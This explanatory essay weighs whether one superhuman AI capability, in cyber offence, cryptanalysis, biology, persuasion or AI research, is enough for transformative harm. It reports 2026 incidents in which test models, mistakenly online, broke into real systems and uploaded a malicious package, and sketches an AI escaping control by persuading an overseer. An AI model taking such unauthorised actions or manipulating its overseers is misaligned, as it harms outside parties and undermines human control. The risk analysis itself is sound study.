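Some of the best evidence about real systems comes from accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported no sign of concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned,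 because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other organisations had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. At the AI Security Institute, agents took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

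Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system includes planning and an understanding of why power is useful, but the Claude models were apparently only trying to finish an exercise. They needed only skill and a network connection to do harm, not a grievance, a long-term goal or a human accomplice who wanted the harm.

The argument from a single strength usually treats a system's missing abilities as obstacles it may or may not overcome. In the Claude incidents, though, poor judgement made things worse, since a model better at judging whether its targets were real might have stopped. That weakness would have lowered the model's average score, so anyone who relied on the average would have thought it safer than an equally skilled hacker with good judgement.

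However, the incidents are not evidence of catastrophic ability. A few unintended break-ins are far less harmful than ten million deaths, and the people running a test can switch the model off once they notice a break-in.

### The PHP flaws as a test of impact

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would work faster than the people installing the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

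Conditions were close to ideal for attackers, because much of the web had the same two flaws and the warning about them had reached attackers earlier than planned. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

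The danger in such an episode depends on a race between attackers and repairs. Suppose that in every period of h days, half of the servers that are still vulnerable get the fix. Then

share still vulnerable after t days = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 7 days and attackers need three weeks to build a working attack, they find one server in eight still open. If AI lets them do it in one day, they find 91 percent open. To get back to one in eight, the defenders would have to cut h from a week to eight hours. The share still open depends only on the ratio of t to h, so if attackers become 20 times faster, repairs have to become 20 times faster to keep it the same.

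If the number of vulnerable servers halved every week, about 61 percent would still have been vulnerable on 26 October. The real figure may have been much lower, since people patch faster during a scare this large. Either way, wide exposure and capable AI were not enough to produce a disaster within five days. Operators could also take a site partly offline, which no test of the model's skill would have included.

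A single case offers little reassurance. Five days is a short time, and thieves who copy data quietly leave little to report. Most importantly, the defenders found these flaws first. If a criminal group had, the repairs would not have started until somebody noticed the break-ins.

### How long defenders stay ahead

Attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, so much depends on who has it first. Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, but that lead was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's early results within a month. OpenAI later took a similar precaution with Astra, which it said had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company at first limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious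 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restrictions of this kind don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The institute doesn't assume that open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. If they do, defenders will have about half a year to prepare after a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, before anyone can download a model that has it.

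Half a year is enough time to update a browser, but not to replace a water plant's control system that has been untouched since it was installed. Large software companies will therefore benefit from AI-assisted defence first, and small hospitals and towns last. Glasswing's count of 10,000 serious flaws found also does not show how many have been repaired.

The case for defence is better in the long run. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, argues that models will eventually find all the old flaws. Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, quotes him as expecting "two years of pretty scary disclosures" on the way to safer software. The curl result fits his view, because Mythos Preview found almost nothing new in a program that people and machines had already searched thoroughly. But programmers keep writing new code, and few projects have maintainers as careful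 as curl's.

So far the pessimists' timetable looks too fast. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, issued a joint warning about AI-powered attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes it: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Epoch AI had already noted a sceptical argument that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which rivalled Mythos Preview on several tests, without any cyber catastrophe. Reports since then describe many break-ins and considerable alarm, but nothing near Sotala's threshold.

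### Breaking the mathematics

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes, is the clearest example of a narrow capability with effects across society. Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but apparently very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Nobody has proved that reversing them is hard. People trust them because specialists have tried to find an efficient method for decades without success.

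Someone who found a quick solution would need no skill in hacking networks or deceiving people. The solution would exploit a flaw shared by everyone who relied on the same mathematics. An ordinary patch wouldn't fix this, because every server, phone and bank card that uses the old mathematics would have to switch to a different kind.

AI has begun to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks discovered with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and was 200 to 1,000 times faster than anything from earlier human research, according to an account on Human Progress. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the performance was superhuman in the strict sense,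 because no human specialist had done as well.

The discoveries that frightened governments came later, and the companies that made them have not published them. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, and the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

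News reports have sometimes confused this with another result. On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, links the NSA's advice to those findings, but according to the joint statement, the two are unrelated. The lattice attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer.

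The companies won't name the weakened methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Prince, whose company received a briefing, told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

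An attacker therefore also needs a lot of computing power, which for now only governments and a few very large companies have. The attacker needs encrypted material to work on too, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting it to read later. A future discovery could thus expose messages that people are sending today. If someone sends a file in 2026 that must stay secret until 2046, and a spy keeps a copy, changing the encryption in 2027 won't protect that copy.

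Some effects have occurred without any attack. Bitcoin, which uses similar cryptography to prove who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14 percent after the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The US government had already moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030.

VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing down. She supports care about what researchers disclose, but thinks that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need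 more cryptography*). She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

She is probably right about containment. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third could well do the same. A pause would help only if the world could finish changing its encryption before somebody else caught up, and the federal deadline for that change is still years away. The fear of theft is a better reason to secure the results than to avoid looking for weaknesses. The timing could also have been worse, as the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in July (quoted in Willison, 2026), because the move to new methods was already under way and AI can test the replacements before everyone depends on them.

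If the replacements hold, repairs will be enormously expensive and many old secrets will be exposed. That would be an important change, and nobody could make the weakness secret again once it was public, but it would fall well short of an industrial revolution. If AI broke the replacements as well, people would have to rebuild online banking, private communication and software updates on some other basis, and this one capability could reasonably be called transformative.

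### What cyber skill is enough for

The record supports the middle reading of "suffices", in which a capability is combined with resources that people already supply. A model with strong cyber skills, an internet connection and an ordinary target can break into real organisations, and several models did so during the 2026 tests without anyone intending it. This is enough for serious harm but has not been enough for a catastrophe, which would also require access to essential systems, lasting damage and defenders who fail to respond in time.

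Even in cryptanalysis, one superhuman capability is not literally enough by itself, because breaking a code is useless without computing power and something to decode. Break-ins can yield money, passwords and computers, which gives some support to the idea that a system could use its skill at cyber offence to gain other strengths. But none of the disclosed incidents reportedly involved a model using its access to make itself better at anything else.

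These models are also more general than AlphaFold. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, observes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent, and that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer. This favours judging a model by its strongest capability, since a weakness like that wouldn't protect a hospital from a cyberattack. But the attack would involve programming, planning and persistence, and a model with all of those skills is already good at a large share of office work.

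## Biological expertise and persuasion: strengths that work through people

A cyberattack can run from start to finish on computers. But an AI system that knows a great deal about viruses can do nothing with them until somebody goes into a laboratory, and a persuasive system has no effect until somebody changes their mind. For both capabilities, a superhuman score is only the first of three things to measure. The score is what the system achieves on a test. Uplift is the difference that access to the system makes to what a person can achieve:

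uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The outcome is what then happens in the world, such as an outbreak or a different election result. A high score makes uplift more likely, and uplift makes the outcome more likely, but each link needs its own evidence.

### Better than virologists on paper

In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would get a question with four statements right about once in 16 tries.

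Expert virologists, who could look things up but not ask colleagues or AI, averaged 22 percent. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of them on questions from the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Scores have kept rising. By late 2025, the best models beat people with biology PhDs by up to 60 percent on a separate set of open-ended questions, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a model from late 2026, among the best on the 107 virology questions that don't require images. The report adds that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack. METR points out that developers used to cite poor scores as evidence that a model was safe, but can't any more because models beat the experts on most such tests.

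This knowledge helps people on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the virology questions to people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI, more than the experts scored. Only ten people took the written tests, though each answered many questions.

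The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 percent, while novices using them scored 25 percent. So people were limiting the result even before any lab work.

AISI found a similar benefit when non-experts wrote laboratory plans. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. The share of people who succeed rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 percent succeed without AI, for example, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the share to 54 percent, which is 2.7 times as many people.

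### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether the benefit carries over to physical work. The study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

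For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and clear goals, but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

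The measured uplift on the core tasks was therefore slightly negative, but nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from multiplying a novice's chance of success by about 0.25 to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

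Their other results lean towards a modest benefit. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

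Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate the models' abilities because experts write the questions. Unlike novices, experts know what to ask and can often spot a bad answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

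### Bad hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better models would not help novices much, because novices would still need hands-on practice.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one core task, in which people had to choose the right materials and method before starting any physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

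But many of those 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people began the physical work with a plan that could have succeeded, so the success rate for the physical work may have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice on a step that required only a computer.

Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If all of them had found a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the physical work.

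o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists, but models from the same generation failed at a neighbouring task. "Biological expertise" therefore covers several abilities, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the rest. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. They still described trials with newer models as future work.

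A model that supplied expert judgement could help people who already have basic laboratory skills far more than it helped the students in Hong and colleagues' trial. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn these skills within weeks, whereas expert judgement takes years. American colleges and universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone, so plenty of people have the skills but not the judgement. Hong and colleagues didn't test such people. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

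The trial also made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and all the materials, which someone trying to cause harm would have to obtain without attracting attention.

### From uplift to an outbreak

No real cases show how much uplift raises the risk of a catastrophe, so the evidence for this link is expert opinion. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before the results of the trial were known, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the virologists expected 40 percent. The actual figure was 5 percent.

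The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

So they expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk. One way to make sense of this is to split the original 0.3 percent into a part a that grows in proportion to novices' success and a part b that does not:

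a + b = 0.3 and 5a + b = 0.7

This gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. On this reading, about a third of the risk depends on how well novices do in a laboratory, and the rest comes from people and accidents that helping novices would not affect. The numbers are rough, because the respondents did not make this calculation and their forecasts of the trial were poor. But these numbers show why a large uplift may produce a much smaller change in the outcome.

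### Designing a poison and making one

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that used AI to design drugs, demonstrated the gap between design and production with a much narrower system than a chatbot. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to discuss how such software could be misused. Its scientists decided to make their software, which normally avoided toxic molecules, look for them instead.

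Within six hours, an AI drug-discovery model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous (Asimov Press, *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*). Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) presented the result as a warning to their own field in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

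It is an almost perfect example of a single superhuman ability, since no chemist could draw up such a list in an afternoon. But the molecules existed only on a computer, and a prediction of toxicity can be wrong. Turning one into a weapon would require a way to make it, the ingredients, a suitable laboratory and a means of using it, and the software supplied none of these. Von Csefalvay (2022) also objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has enough chemical weapons. If existing poisons are deadly enough and the hard part is making them, thousands of new designs add very little.

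A later case did reach production. In 2026 Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had designed working viruses, which infect only bacteria, with an AI model trained on genetic sequences. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) doubts that the viruses were very new, and compares the model to one that has memorised a famous poem and produces a slightly altered version. The model produced the sequences, but a laboratory still had to make the viruses.

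### More persuasive than champion debaters

Persuasion is easier to study than biological attack, because researchers can pay thousands of people to talk to a chatbot and then ask whether they changed their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

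Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a 51 percent increase would turn a 10-point shift in opinion into one of about 15 points. Both methods increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the listener. A developer that tests only the ordinary version of a model may therefore underestimate how persuasive others could make it.

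The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much their views shifted compared with a non-political chat.

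| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average, so AI is superhuman at this task.

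The AI's advantage seems to be speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

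### What people did, and what lasted

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When the participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

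An AI's measured effect on opinions may also be a poor guide to its effect on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI asked people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

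Those correlations come from only 15 and 8 versions, so they can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it gained signatures mainly among people who already supported it, which is still useful to a campaign.

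### How far this is from social manipulation

Bostrom imagined an AI that could use social manipulation to win support and escape human control. The experiments measured much milder influence, on people who had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. These participants had little to lose by giving a signature or a few pence.

For mass persuasion, the number of people reached matters as much as the effect on each:

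average shift in the population = share reached × average shift among those reached

If a campaign got a tenth of all voters into a conversation as effective as those in the expert comparison, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points that day and about 0.2 points several months later. This might decide a very close election if the conversations took place just before it, but it would not give anyone lasting control of a country. Reaching a tenth of voters would also be difficult, because few will spend 14 minutes texting a campaign without being paid.

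A few AI companies already have the audience that a campaign lacks, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company with a popular chatbot could also repeat its message, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading. The same persuasive ability is therefore more worrying when one of these companies has it than when a campaign does.

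An AI trying to escape human control might need to persuade only one person with the right password. Its average persuasiveness would be a poor guide to the risk, because one unusually susceptible person would be enough. As with a cyberattack, the AI could keep trying until somebody raised the alarm. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of persuading each person, it would have a 63 percent chance of persuading at least one person out of 100. If one in ten of those who refused reported it, and the first report ended the attempt, the chance of success would fall to about 9 percent.

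Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that AI systems could influence the people whose job is to check them. Those people might talk to a system for hours every day, so it would have all the exposure it needed. Knowing that they were dealing with an AI may not protect them much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make the messages less persuasive.

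## Research speed: whether one capability can produce the others

AlphaFold's skill at predicting molecular structures doesn't give it other skills, and winning an argument doesn't make a chatbot better at chemistry. Skill at research may be different, because a system could use it to acquire the skills it lacks. In the strongest reading of the claim that one capability is enough, that capability can be narrow as long as it can produce the others.

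Bostrom distinguishes between a system's direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is what the system can do with the abilities it already has, and indirect reach adds what it could do through things it might build, including better versions of itself. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thought that his three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but may have the same indirect reach, since each could ultimately produce the others.

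A capability that can ultimately produce the others may take a long time to do so. In 1900 the Moon was outside humanity's direct reach but turned out to be within its indirect reach. Getting there took 69 years and, by the end, about 400,000 workers. If an AI system needed that long to turn one skill into the rest, everybody else would have time to catch up or switch it off. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the system could gain the other skills and what other resources it would need.

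### Which research would be enough

In *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of blog posts, Karnofsky argued that AI able to do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology would be enough to make this the most important century in history. He thought this would hold even if the AI was narrower than a general intelligence. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AIs that do research could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers to run them on.

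All of science is hardly one capability, though, since it includes growing cells and repairing telescopes as well as having ideas. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI only has to automate AI research. People do that job almost entirely on computers. They read papers, think of an idea, run an experiment and interpret the result. He expected an enormous number of automated researchers to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. The systems they produced could then take on everything else, including robotics.

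There are good reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also understand their own work better than anyone else's, and automating it would give them a large advantage over their rivals. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

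### When the loop speeds up

Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better AI systems. Software matters more than hardware in this loop because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

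But a larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Bostrom put the balance in one line, which *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the same reading group, gives as

growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The loop speeds up only if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance with each round of improvement.

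Suppose one round of research doubles the quality of an AI company's software, so that the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling is harder. If finishing it in the same time would take 1.65 times as many researchers, the company has more than it needs, and the next round is quicker. If it would take 2.4 times as many, the company has too few, and the next round is slower.

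Chan and colleagues measure this balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. Let A be the quality of the software. When AI does all the research and the chips stay the same,

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), and r = λ/β

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When A doubles, the workforce must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the pace steady, and the doubling itself makes the workforce grow by a factor of 2. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

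The best estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

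The central values support the believers' case less strongly than they appear to. The 90 percent intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when companies were buying chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. That would make the estimates of r too high for a company whose stock of chips stays the same. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

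A high r doesn't show that the system would become good at everything, because A is a single number and doesn't distinguish between abilities. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on problems where a computer can check an answer immediately, so a model can learn from millions of its own attempts. AI research has many such problems. Biology has fewer, since a model can't learn how a new drug behaves in a human liver by trying a million variations overnight. The loop might therefore run for years and produce a system that is extraordinary at some tasks and ordinary at others. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility and think it would give society more time to respond.

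### The part that stays slow

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a simple rule about speeding up part of a job. If the part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Under Amdahl's law, making 90 percent of a project instant speeds it up only 10 times, because the rest takes as long as before. A ten-month project would still take one month. Benjamin Jones's model of research allows a larger gain, because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on whatever is still slow.

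Automating AI research may still be unsafe despite this limit. A tenfold speedup, which is Jones's threshold for transformative AI, would fit ten years of progress into one.

The share of research tasks that AI can do could also rise above 90 percent. At 95 percent the limit is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that every improvement in AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If each 1 percent improvement in the technology reduces that share by half a percent, making the technology four times as good halves the share and doubles Amdahl's limit. The rate at which the human share shrinks may matter more than its current size.

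It probably won't shrink smoothly, because the tasks people still do are the ones AI has so far failed at. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Some delays don't depend on human skill, such as the main training run of a leading model, which can take three months or more. If a company needs a year to produce a new generation of models and everything except a three-month run becomes instant, it can produce four generations a year. To go faster, it would have to shorten the run or keep improving one model without retraining it from the beginning. Companies already do some of both, but nobody knows the limits of either.

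### Ideas need chips

Even a brilliant idea for training AI is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing takes computing power (compute). If compute and researchers are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then millions of AI researchers will mostly be waiting for compute.

The length of the queue depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the measure that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Suppose compute and labour carry equal weight in research, and labour grows a hundredfold while compute for experiments stays fixed.

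| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row is right. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to cheaper compute by shifting their spending heavily towards it, compute must be a good substitute for researchers. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58 and an explosion is possible, provided ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

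But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and those models have grown enormously. An experiment of that size became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and companies kept buying the compute for it. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments this way, their estimate of σ drops to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

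So the same 27 observations can imply either that limited compute will hardly slow the loop or that it will stop it. In the second case, the loop could still explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments as constant. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result.

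Researchers can often learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth the size of the largest reliably carry over to the largest, a company can run a thousand small tests for the price of one at full size. Whitfill and Wu reply that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones, and methods that work well at small scale may stop working as models grow.

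More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for large models and for experiments in the same proportion, so companies train larger models and need larger experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running them, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A company with a fixed number of chips can relieve one of these shortages only by making another worse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in December 2026.

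### Is research a narrow skill?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think people overrate research in general. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they predict that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They say that research and development has produced only about 20 percent of past growth in labour productivity, and that much of the rest came from equipment. Companies also improve their technology by using it, without doing research.

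This argument is about where the value comes from, which isn't quite the same as what starts the change. Aschenbrenner would still have been right if automated research led within a year or two to AI that could do most jobs, even if an accountant credited nearly all of the gains to those jobs.

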